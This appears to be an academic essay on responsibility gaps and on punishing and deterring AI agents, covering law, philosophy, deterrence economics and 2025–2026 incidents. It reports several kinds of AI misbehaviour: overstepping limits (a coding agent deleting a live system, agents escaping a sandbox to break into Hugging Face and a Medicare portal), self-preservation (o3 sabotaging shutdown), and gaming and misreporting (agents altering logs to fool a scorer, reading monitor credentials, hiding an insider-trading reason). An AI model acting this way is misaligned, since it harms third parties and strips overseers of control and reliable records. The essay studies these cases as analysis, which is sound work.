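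Danaher objects that it would be unfair to call people reckless just for making a robot that can act independently, since we don't treat the makers of other useful devices that way. This is a good objection to a blanket rule, but Porter would judge whether each particular risk was justified. Matthias allows that an elevator company might be responsible for selling its product without warning of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is different only if blame must concern the exact thing the machine did.

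Even on Porter's view, nobody is to blame for Tom's injury if the care home chose the robot for good reasons and everyone took proper care. But Tom can still ask the manager and the developers to explain the injury, and they cannot refuse by saying that the robot acted by itself.

### Sharing blame or accepting it in advance

The gap argument also seems to assume that nobody is responsible if no single person had enough control. But a car maker, a software supplier, a regulator and a driver may each have had some control over a crash, in which case they could share the blame. Danaher replies that each share may be too small to match the harm. If 200 engineers each made a trivial oversight and someone died, each would deserve mild criticism, but their combined oversights would not make any one of them guilty of a serious wrong.

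However, the blame need not be shared equally. If ten engineers reported a fault and a manager released the product anyway, the manager deserves most of the blame. The company may also deserve blame in its own right, if Christian List is correct that an organisation can be a responsible agent. Blaming the company may not satisfy the public. Danaher recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis many people wanted individual bankers punished, not just their banks fined.

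Someone could also accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. Danaher discusses a proposal, which he credits to Hellström, to treat the senior managers of a robotics company like military commanders, who take responsibility for their troops' misdeeds. The managers would know the rule when they entered the business, which would make it fairer to blame them and would encourage them to build in safeguards such as off switches.

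Danaher warns that such a rule could punish people who do not deserve it. The Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for his troops' war crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know what they were doing. A strict rule might also discourage companies from developing cars that would save lives, and it would be hard to apply to a robot built by a loose network of programmers with no managers.

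Accepting responsibility in advance can create a duty to explain, apologise and pay, but it cannot make someone guilty. A mother who offers to go to prison in her son's place does not deserve to go. An officer who agreed to answer for a weapon could give the victims' relatives some of what Sparrow thinks they are owed, but the agreement alone would not make the officer deserve punishment.

### Whether the gap matters

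Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that there may be no one to blame for some harm caused by AI, but deny that this is a moral problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions, and we accept this in order to have bridges. Simpson and Müller would accept similar failures by AI if using it reduced the overall risk and kept the risk to each person low, and if the AI failed as rarely as the technology allowed.

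Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that Simpson and Müller assume a standard of reasonable care that does not yet exist for AI. Engineers know how to inspect a bridge but have less experience with systems whose behaviour depends on data from many suppliers and users. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also fear that people who can regularly escape blame will take less care. These objections show that companies need clear standards before they can rely on Simpson and Müller's defence, but they do not show that the defence would fail once companies had met those standards.

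Danaher suggests that the gap could even be useful to people who think the law should aim to reduce harm instead of giving wrongdoers what they deserve. If the public had to accept that many robot accidents have no culprit, it might become more open to this approach elsewhere. Air accident investigators already look for causes without assigning blame, partly because pilots who fear punishment may hide their mistakes. But this works only if airlines and manufacturers have to explain what happened, because a company that used the gap as an excuse to say nothing would make future accidents harder to prevent.

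### Blaming the nearest human

People may also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology by putting the blame on the human operator.

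Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone before the car hit and killed Herzberg. Investigators found that the software had not correctly identified Herzberg as a pedestrian and that Uber had supervised its test drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, since she could have watched the road. But people find it hard to stay alert while watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber should have planned for this.

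*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a more recent case. In December 2025, Amazon's AI coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect in a service that tracks customers' spending. Instead, it deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon blamed "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani reply that the engineer had no way to interrupt the agent, and that Amazon required two people to approve changes but had not extended this rule to AI agents.

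The permissions mattered, as Amazon said, but the company had also decided how its agents could use them, and the phrase "user error" draws attention away from that decision. Medsker and Virmani warn that requiring a human to approve a machine's actions can make this worse. Unless the reviewer has enough information and time, and the power to refuse, the main effect may be to give the company someone to blame.

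### When the kind of harm was foreseeable

People often foresee roughly what might go wrong without foreseeing how. The maker of Matthias's robot dog could not have known that it would learn to gallop, but could have known that a robot experimenting with its movements might run into a child. Matthias says that a statistical prediction is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to assign responsibility. But people can be responsible without certain knowledge, as a driver is who speeds past a school and hits a child, knowing only that one might run out.

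English and Scottish law take a similar view of negligence. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. An eight-year-old boy knocked one into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child, even though the explosion was not.

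The kind of harm that must be foreseeable should not be defined too broadly. Everyone who builds a learning machine knows that it might do something harmful, and if that were enough for blame, Danaher's objection about fairness would succeed. A reasonable test is whether the danger was specific enough to suggest a precaution. Knowing only that something might go wrong doesn't suggest one, but knowing that a robot dog might run into a child suggests limiting its speed, and knowing that a coding agent might delete a live system suggests requiring approval first.

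Blaming people for the decision to deploy the machine works well in these cases. A manufacturer that ignored an obvious need for a speed limit would be to blame for the child's injury, even if nobody at the company had foreseen that the robot would gallop. An army would be to blame for the soldiers' deaths if it knew its weapon might attack people who were surrendering and used it anyway. It is also easier to share blame, because investigators can ask who knew of the danger and who could have reduced it. Accepting responsibility in advance is less important when someone is already at fault, though it might get the victim an explanation sooner.

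The claim that the gap is harmless fails if the makers ignored a precaution they could easily have taken, since Simpson and Müller themselves require failures to be as rare as the technology allows. The claim is more convincing for another of Matthias's examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a cancer, because a missed cancer is more dangerous. If it wrongly tells a woman that she has cancer, they can explain that they foresaw this kind of mistake and had a good reason to accept the risk. They may have done nothing wrong, but they still owe her that explanation.

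What developers can foresee also changes with experience. OpenAI's developers could say the Hugging Face break-in surprised them, but a developer whose agents did the same thing now would have a much weaker excuse.

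## Punishing an artificial or enhanced agent

In 2015 Swiss police seized Random Darknet Shopper, a computer program that had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport from an online marketplace. Its creators had given it $100 in bitcoin each week to buy something for an art exhibition. The authorities eventually returned the program and everything it had bought except the Ecstasy. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) ask whether the criminal law could go beyond seizing a machine and convict it, especially when no human is to blame for what it did.

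H.L.A. Hart defines punishment as a consequence, normally considered unpleasant, that a legal authority deliberately imposes on an offender for breaking a legal rule. An engineer who wipes a faulty program is therefore only repairing a product. Wiping the program would be a punishment if a court had convicted it of an offence and ordered the wipe in response.

### What each aim of punishment needs

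Some people think that wrongdoers should be punished because they deserve it, even if this makes nobody safer. They would punish a frail old man who will never kill again for a murder he committed decades ago. Such punishment requires a culpable offender for whom the penalty is bad. Robert Sparrow doubts that machines can suffer, which is a serious obstacle to punishing them on this ground. But desert also limits punishment. It forbids executing a jaywalker, even if the execution would save lives by frightening other pedestrians. Abbott and Sarch see no reason to think that this limit protects a machine without feelings or interests. Desert therefore gives little reason either to punish such a machine or to spare it.

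To be deterred, an agent must learn of the penalty, connect it with what it is about to do, and stand to lose something that helps it reach its goals, but it need not be able to suffer. The philosopher Peter Asaro objects that a penalty can deter only agents that recognise their own choices as similar to those that got others punished. Abbott and Sarch accepted in 2019 that AI would probably not respond to punishment in this way, but argued that destroying a program could still deter its developers and owners, who would lose the money it earned.

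Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that AI agents themselves now respond to incentives. An agent may move work to the cloud if old hardware makes a tool slow, and they expect it to try to avoid fines too. Their argument does not require the agent to be conscious.

Incapacitation requires even less of an offender, because a locked cell stops a burglar whether or not he understands why he is there. Switching off a machine also stops it whether or not it understands, provided that no copy continues what it was doing.

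Reform usually means that offenders come to see what they did wrong or learn another way to live. Engineers can retrain a model without persuading it of anything, but the retraining may not teach it what they intended. Arbel and colleagues compare training to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room. The puppy may learn only that it should use the bedroom instead. Similarly, a model punished for lying to customers might still lie to suppliers.

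Condemnation depends mainly on its audience. Convicting an offender can communicate to the victim and the public that the offender did wrong, even if the offender understands nothing. Abbott and Sarch consider the argument that punishing robots would satisfy their victims psychologically. They worry that this would give in to mob justice, and that convicting a machine might suggest that it is an actor on a par with a human being and has rights of its own. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, raise the possibility of a "satisfaction gap" between the punishment people want for AI and what the law provides. Deleting an AI system might do little for a victim who wants remorse.

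### Hallevy's three models

Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, proposed three ways to apply criminal law to harm done by AI:

- **Perpetration via another:** the machine is an innocent instrument, like a small child whom an adult sends to steal a wallet. A man who programs a robot to burn down a factory is therefore the arsonist.
- **Natural probable consequence:** a programmer or user did not intend the offence but should have foreseen it. For example, someone tells an agent to raise money by any means, and it defrauds investors.
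- **Direct liability:** the machine itself is guilty if it meets every requirement of the offence, including the mental ones.

The machine itself is punished only under direct liability. Courts already convict companies, and Hallevy sees no substantive legal difference between convicting a company and convicting an AI system.

A British case shows what direct liability might involve. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told Sarai, his Replika chatbot, that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. "That's very wise," the chatbot replied. Police later arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, thinks a human who had sent the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory. In *R v Gianetto* (1997), the court said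 a man who replied "oh goody" when someone told him of a plan to kill his wife would have given enough encouragement to be an accessory.

Krook points out that the law does not recognise a chatbot as a person or as capable of having a guilty mind. He also describes a case that does not fit well with perpetration via another. AI agents can now hire people through online platforms, so an agent might pay a courier to deliver a package without telling her that it contains stolen goods. The courier would then be the innocent instrument of a machine that planned the crime but cannot be guilty of it. Krook finds holding the agent responsible unsatisfying in practice and would rather extend the liability of users, hired workers and developers.

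### Abbott and Sarch's verdict

Abbott and Sarch focus on what they call "Hard AI Crime", in which a machine does something that would be criminal for a person and no identifiable human acted with criminal fault. They imagine a program that buys necessities for student rooms, learns from users' posts that some people define "necessities" broadly, and orders Ecstasy, which its developers could not reasonably have foreseen.

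The main objection to convicting the program is that it has no guilty mind. Courts get round this problem for companies by attributing an employee's intention to the company. They could attribute a developer's intention to a program in the same way, but in a Hard AI Crime no developer has a guilty intention.

Legislators could instead create strict liability offences for machines. Duff's objection to convicting the blameless has less force for a machine with no interests. But even strict liability offences normally require a voluntary act, meaning a bodily movement guided by conscious thought. Abbott and Sarch suggest that a statute could avoid this requirement by giving machines a duty to prevent certain harms and punishing them for failing to do so.

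Their most ambitious answer is to define mental states by what a system does. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they suggest that a driverless car intends to hit a pedestrian if it looks for ways to make the collision more likely and adjusts its driving accordingly. A car that turns to follow a man who has jumped aside would meet this test, but one that only fails to brake would not. A system might know something if it says so when asked, relies on it in its plans, and changes those plans on learning that it is false.

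Abbott and Sarch conclude that there is a coherent case for punishing AI, but that doing so is not justified. They argue that it would require radical legal changes, might harm innocent owners and users, and could encourage claims that machines have rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, possibly along with expanded civil liability.

Abbott and Sarch's conclusion partly reflects what AI could do in 2019. If machines now respond to penalties, punishing them has a benefit that Abbott and Sarch did not count. But a civil fine or the loss of a licence could provide the same incentive without a criminal conviction, so this benefit supports penalties more than it supports prosecution.

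### What a machine could lose

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists possible sanctions, including disabling or deregistering an agent, banning it from certain activities, confiscating its assets, and modifying or destroying it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adds milder measures for agents that collude. An operator could cut off their communication, their shared memory or some of their tools, or exclude them from the network where they trade.

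Other agents could also impose a sanction by refusing to deal with the offender. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that once someone has verified a breach, each agent that deals with the offender should reduce the offender's privileges in proportion, and restore them when the offender has put things right. The proposal is modelled on a band of hunters that shunned a member, Cephu, until he rejoined it. Cephu had to live among these people, but an agent that exists for a single task may have no future dealings to lose. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later conduct.

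A loss deters an agent only if it interferes with something the agent is trying to do. A fine does little to deter a travel-booking agent if its user pays it. Losing computing power is more serious, because no program can run without it.

The threat of shutdown might also work, but an agent that sees shutdown as an obstacle might disable the switch instead of obeying the law. In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, which Arbel and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy.

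*Superintelligence and Law* points out that developers may not want to build in sanctions that would lose them business. A company that rents out an agent loses income for every day the agent is suspended. That loss makes suspension a useful way to penalize the company, but it also gives the company a reason to make its agents hard to suspend.

### Whether penalties change what models do

In a 2023 simulation, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a stock trader under pressure from its managers. It made an illegal trade on inside information and then hid its reason from them. Later experiments have tested the effect of penalties more directly.

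In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve language models to recommend a supplier of toner cartridges, a purchase covered by an environmental regulation. The cheapest supplier with the required certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. The researchers varied whether the rule was a command or a neutral statement that a regulation existed. Enforcement ranged from no mention of a fine, through a $2,400 fine with an "unlikely" audit, to a $7,200 fine with a "likely" audit.

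Several models obeyed the rule less often when they knew about the small fine than when they had heard of no fine. If they had simply been comparing costs, the small fine should have made little difference, because it only equalled the saving and the company would probably never have to pay it. The table gives the percentage of trials in which six of these models chose a certified supplier.

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine | Neutral wording, small fine |
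|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 96 | 96 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 40 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 81 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 71 | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 10 |

The researchers ran each combination only 25 times, so small differences may be due to chance, but the largest falls are too big to be. Okamoto and colleagues compare these falls to the result of a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as a price for lateness.

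Stronger enforcement made some models comply more often. Gemini went back to obeying the command every time when the fine was large and an audit likely. The experiment changed both together, so it cannot separate their effects. News that another company had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8 to 92 per cent. But when the wording was neutral, the fine small and the request urgent, no model complied with the rule in more than 9 per cent of trials.

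Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of the fine out of the instructions given to models such as Gemini. A company can do this, but a legislature has to publish its penalties, and an agent that can search the web may find them. The experiment also provides little evidence about punishing the agent itself, since the company would have paid the fine.

Experiments with simulated markets come closer to punishment, because fines reduce the profits the agents are trying to earn. In *Institutional AI* (2026), language models ran companies, chose how much to produce, and could raise prices by jointly holding back supply. A system of warnings, fines and suspensions substantially reduced this collusion. Over 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, but only 12 suspensions.

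*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from a market in which the companies set prices. Another language model acted as a warden and fined them, but the fines generally had only a minor effect and sometimes did not help. They usually came to a few per cent of total profit. In both experiments the companies still made more than they would have under full competition.

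How a fine is calculated may matter as much as its size. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) draws on an economic model by Joseph Harrington in which a fixed fine does not change the price that an established cartel eventually charges, because the cartel would pay the same fine whether it overcharged by $1 or $10. In the model, the price falls if damages rise with the overcharge or if detection becomes more likely.

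Agents might also avoid penalties by going where nobody imposes them. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which language models chose between a group that punished free-riders and one that did not. Models trained for reasoning consistently chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated. Penalties can evidently change models' behaviour, but models that reason better may also be better at avoiding them.

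### The swarm that fixed the internet

Even a well-designed penalty fails if it falls on the wrong agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with a story set in 2030. A woman accepts her Claude app's offer to speed up her home internet. The Claude agent makes seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service based on GPT-7. Small Qwen agents examine her router and nearby access points, while Alexa, which runs her household devices, coordinates with all these agents. Twenty minutes later, Alexa reports that her connection can be 60 per cent better.

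Three months later, two FBI agents knock on her door. Her network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's, and this may be a crime. The Qwen agents, which no longer exist, had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service run by AI. MeshBoost blames data from its users. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised one of the connections, and nobody admits to sending it.

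The FBI first needs to establish what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, the link between an artificial agent's action and the human or company behind it. A criminal may have used GPT-7 to trap an innocent Claude, or a MeshBoost agent may have carelessly given an assurance that the access points were open to the public. A court cannot decide whether anyone was malicious or negligent until investigators find out who sent the agent that acted.

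To penalise the agent itself, the authorities also need to establish its thick identity, the boundaries that make it one lasting unit with its own goals, so that they can direct the penalty at that unit. If all the Claude copies want the same thing, suspending one may achieve nothing, because another can finish its work. If the mysterious Claude was pursuing a different goal for MeshBoost, suspending the woman's Claude leaves the culprit free to act.

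Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain the difficulty. Whenever either twin does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty can do as she likes. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna may even confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. The authorities would have to punish Betty alone in the first situation and both twins in the second, so they need to know what each twin wants. This is harder to find out about machines, because two agents can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

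Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is not enough, because the human or company that the authorities would punish may be unable to predict what the machine will do. They give the example of a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Walmart may have had no way to predict it, while the employee could have prevented it by not killing anyone. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can retrain a model, whereas Walmart cannot rewrite an employee's character. But retraining is imperfect too, and users who rent an agent often cannot retrain it at all. Arbel and colleagues propose to create suitable targets for punishment by having AI agents run a new kind of company, which humans would own.

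### Innocent copies and new names

Suppose a million people use the same model, and one copy helps its user defraud a pensioner. If a court ordered the developer to delete the model, the deletion would also end the copies that were helping other people with homework and tax returns. Those copies did nothing wrong, and punishing them looks like jailing a whole family for one member's crime.

How serious this objection is depends on where the fault lies. If training gave the model a general willingness to help with fraud, every copy is dangerous, which is a good reason to withdraw or retrain them all. Manufacturers likewise recall every car with a brake defect, including those that have not crashed. If the user's instructions caused the fraud, the other copies may be harmless, and deleting them would protect nobody. Neither case justifies blaming every copy, because we do not punish people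 for crimes they would have committed in someone else's position.

If the copies of a model feel nothing, the people who rely on them bear the loss when they are deleted. A hospital might lose the program that schedules its surgeries because a swindler misused the same model elsewhere. If the copies could suffer or valued their own existence, deleting them would wrong the copies too. A court would then have to separate the guilty copy from the others, even if that was inconvenient.

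Courts have occasionally faced this problem with humans. In a Brazilian paternity case that Arbel and colleagues mention, a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support. This is easier to defend than jailing both twins for a murder one of them committed, because the child needed the money and the order did not label either man a criminal.

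A machine can also escape a sanction by returning under a new name. If a marketplace bans an agent for selling fake tickets, the agent's operator can start another copy with the same weights and instructions within minutes. Company directors sometimes do something similar when they abandon a firm with large debts and open a new one. Courts can disqualify those directors because the same people run both firms. The ticket agent's operator may be equally easy to find, but if an agent runs without an operator, there is nobody to disqualify. Giving agents identifiers would help only if marketplaces refused new agents without one.

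The opposite mistake is to punish an agent because it has the same name, even though the agent itself has changed. During a year's suspension, a developer might replace an agent's weights, instructions and memories. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one until none of the originals remains. Extending the suspension would deter the developer but would no longer restrain the agent that caused the harm.

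### Sentencing enhanced people

Enhanced humans are much easier to punish than artificial agents. An enhanced woman who commits fraud has only one body, so the police can arrest her, and she can lose her liberty, savings, career and time with her children. However, some enhancements could change how a sentence affects her.

In 2013, the philosopher Rebecca Roache explored, without recommending, ways that technology could make punishments longer. She was responding to the murder of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old boy in Coventry. His mother and stepfather had starved and beaten him, and each received a life sentence with a minimum of 30 years. Roache wondered whether extending such offenders' lives would allow a punishment closer to what they deserved. She also discussed speeding up an uploaded mind. If it ran a million times faster than a brain, it could experience a thousand years in prison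 in less than nine hours.

Life extension also makes it harder to say how severe an existing sentence is. Suppose a woman of 30 receives 30 years in prison. If she would otherwise live to 80, she loses 60 per cent of her remaining life. If she would live to 800, she loses about 4 per cent, and a judge would have to imprison her for 462 years to take the same share. But the proportion of her life leaves out most of what makes prison hard. Each year in a cell would be as long for her as for anyone else, and her parents might die before her release if they had not had the treatment.

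Very long prison sentences would also outlast many of the reasons for them. After two centuries, a prisoner might hardly remember her crime and might have different values. In *Vinter v United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights held that prisoners serving life must have some prospect of release and a chance of review. That requirement would matter even more for someone facing several centuries in prison, since a judge could not predict what she would be like at the end.

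An agent that can control its own mental states might not suffer in prison. For example, a prisoner might have an implant that lets him switch off boredom and loneliness. If punishment consists in losing one's liberty, he is still fully punished, just as someone who naturally doesn't mind confinement would be. If punishment has to make him suffer, the prison would need to disable the implant. This might be acceptable if the implant did nothing else, but not if it also controlled his epilepsy. The implant would also weaken deterrence, since people have less to fear from a prison sentence they can serve contentedly.

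A court might want to remove an enhancement that an offender used in a crime. Confiscating glasses that read bank cards would be like taking a burglar's tools. But removing an implant could mean operating on someone who refuses surgery, and doctors might be unable to reverse a genetic change. Courts would often do better to restrict what the offender may do with the ability, as they already do when they ban dangerous drivers from the road.

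The hardest case may be an offender who reforms himself before the trial. Suppose a man murders his business partner and then uses a safe and reliable treatment to make himself incapable of violence. Prison is no longer needed to reform him or protect the public. But if the court released him, anyone with access to the treatment could plan a murder and expect to go free afterwards. The court would therefore have a strong reason to imprison him.

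## Enforcing rules against agents more capable than the enforcer

Even a penalty that would hurt an agent does little good if the agent can expect to escape it. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of this problem in an article first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats lawbreaking as a choice that people make when it promises them more than the alternatives. In the simplest version of his model, a penalty deters an offence when

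*p* × *f* > *g*

where *p* is the probability that the offender will face the penalty, *f* is the size of the penalty and *g* is the gain from the offence. Suppose an agent could make $1 million by selling stolen medical records. If half of such thefts lead to a fine, the fine must be above $2 million. If only 2 per cent do, it must be above $50 million.

This version assumes that offenders keep what they gained and are indifferent to risk. A smaller fine would deter an offender who dislikes risk, while one who likes it would need a larger fine. Becker cites American crime figures in which the likelihood of conviction affected the number of offences more than the severity of the sentence did, and infers that criminals tend to like risk. Nobody knows whether artificial agents do, and some may not weigh penalties in this way at all, since several of the models that Okamoto and colleagues tested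 obeyed a rule less often after being told of a small fine.

Becker's model also shows why governments might prefer large fines to good detection. Police and courts are expensive, while a fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money. If offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and fine those few enormous sums, though this works only on offenders who can pay. English-speaking countries came close to this policy in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when they caught few criminals and punished them harshly.

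### Agents that cannot pay

An agent is judgment-proof if it has too few assets, or assets too hard to reach, for a penalty to deter it. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. Suppose the agent selling medical records has $3 million in all, including the proceeds. No fine can cost it more than that, so a fine can deter it only if the probability of paying is above one third. If the probability is 2 per cent, even a billion-dollar fine will not deter it.

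The same limit makes agents careless. Suppose a delivery robot owns $300,000 and might cause an accident costing $1 million. A $10,000 precaution would reduce the chance of the accident from 5 to 3 per cent. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $20,000 of expected harm. But if the robot must pay for every accident it causes, the precaution reduces its expected payments by only $6,000, so the robot has no financial reason to take it. Shavell shows that a negligence rule works better in such cases, because an agent that takes proper care pays nothing. The robot would then spend $10,000 to avoid an expected payment of $15,000. If it owned only $150,000, the negligence rule would fail too, because the expected payment would be $7,500, less than the cost of the precaution.

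Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish offenders who cannot pay from offenders who never come to court. The two problems need different remedies. If an agent cannot pay but is easy to find, a court can look for someone richer who is also responsible, such as the agent's principal. That does not help if nobody knows which agent caused the harm or who sent it.

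Shavell notes that prison can deter people who own nothing. The nearest equivalent for a machine is shutting it down or taking away its computing power. If no available penalty is large enough to deter offenders, the authorities have to make punishment more likely.

### Two break-ins in 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI show how long it can take to discover what artificial agents have done. In July 2026 the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and had tried to isolate the models from the internet.

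In May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training started leaving notes for one another in a shared software store. Late that month an internal team noticed some of these messages and saw that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board and decided they did not need to stop the test. In response to a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the store offline and blocked some of the routes the agents had used. It restarted the tests on 7 July.

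The next day the agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

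The other incident happened earlier but took longer to come out. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending bypassed the access controls of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, the company emailed a government mailbox for tips from the public. Staff opened the message the next afternoon and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September.

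The harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the company as saying the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had seen patients' records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

### Detection and attribution

OpenAI was much better placed than any outside authority to notice the Hugging Face attack. It owned the computers the agents ran on and had records of what they did, including their written reasoning. OpenAI still took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise that its own agents were behind it. An inspector with only the victim's records would probably have needed longer.

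Better use of existing tools might have caught these agents in time, so the delay does not show that they were too clever to catch. Alerts went off on 27 June and 5 July, and OpenAI admits that some early signs could have led it to act sooner. It also says that the monitoring it uses on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. The same tools might still fail against agents that knew about them and tried to avoid them.

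OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in only because it reviewed old records after the Hugging Face attack, and it then reported itself. Relying on such reports is a problem for Becker's model, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to report an incident nobody else has noticed. A legislature could reduce the penalty for companies that report promptly and increase it for those that hide what they know.

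Even after detecting an attack, the victim may not know who is behind it, the problem of thin identity. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used other people's login credentials, which they had found on the internet, so an investigator following the credentials would have started with the wrong people. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in its internal investigation and learned that they were already invalid. If OpenAI had not asked, or had decided to say nothing, Hugging Face might have taken much longer to identify the source.

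Tracing an attack to its source does not settle who is guilty. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the main American computer-crime statute, and how the case differs from the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself onto thousands of computers and disabled many of them. A jury convicted him in 1990, although he had not meant to do so much damage. One difference is that Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI says it did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face's. The statute's main offences require intentional access, so they fit Morris's conduct better than OpenAI's.

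### Speed and scale

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack with the AI safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary of the same title that more than 50 agents joined the new message board within a few hours of its first message. The agents found a way to cheat on OpenAI's test within four hours. When one agent later found a way to make a Hugging Face server return files, hundreds of others were using it within hours.

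Humans took much longer to respond. METR estimates that a full independent investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Punishment can still deter fast acts when it comes much later, as when a murderer goes to prison after a year-long trial. Speed matters more when the agent exists only for one task, because it may be gone before anyone can penalise it. Speed also matters more when the harm is irreversible, because the authorities then need to stop the agent instead of punishing it afterwards.

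About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Large numbers of agents can weaken deterrence even if each agent is no harder to catch than before. If an inspectorate can investigate 500 data thefts a year and agents commit 1,000, half the thefts lead to a fine, and a fine above $2 million deters an agent that stands to gain $1 million. If cheap copying of agents raises the number of thefts to 25,000, the same inspectors reach only 2 per cent, and the fine must be above $50 million.

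Enforcers can use software to increase their capacity. The review that uncovered the Medicare break-in, though nearly two months late, covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", far more than people could have read.

### Concealment

The agents in OpenAI's test also tried to falsify evidence. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would fail them if it detected their cheating, and they spent most of their effort making the cheating look legitimate. Their most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents altered logs, and others found a way to make it look as though they had run a different command. Greenblatt reports that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such false entries.

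Several facts make this evidence less alarming than it sounds. All the false entries that the investigators saw were easily noticed tests. The agents never managed to alter the main record the transcripts came from, at least in the period under investigation. They were trying to fool a program that marked their work, and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But the same skills would help an agent that wanted to deceive an inspector. According to Axios, the agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. The "ethical black box" that Winfield and Jirotka proposed for robots would therefore need to keep its records where the robot could not reach them.

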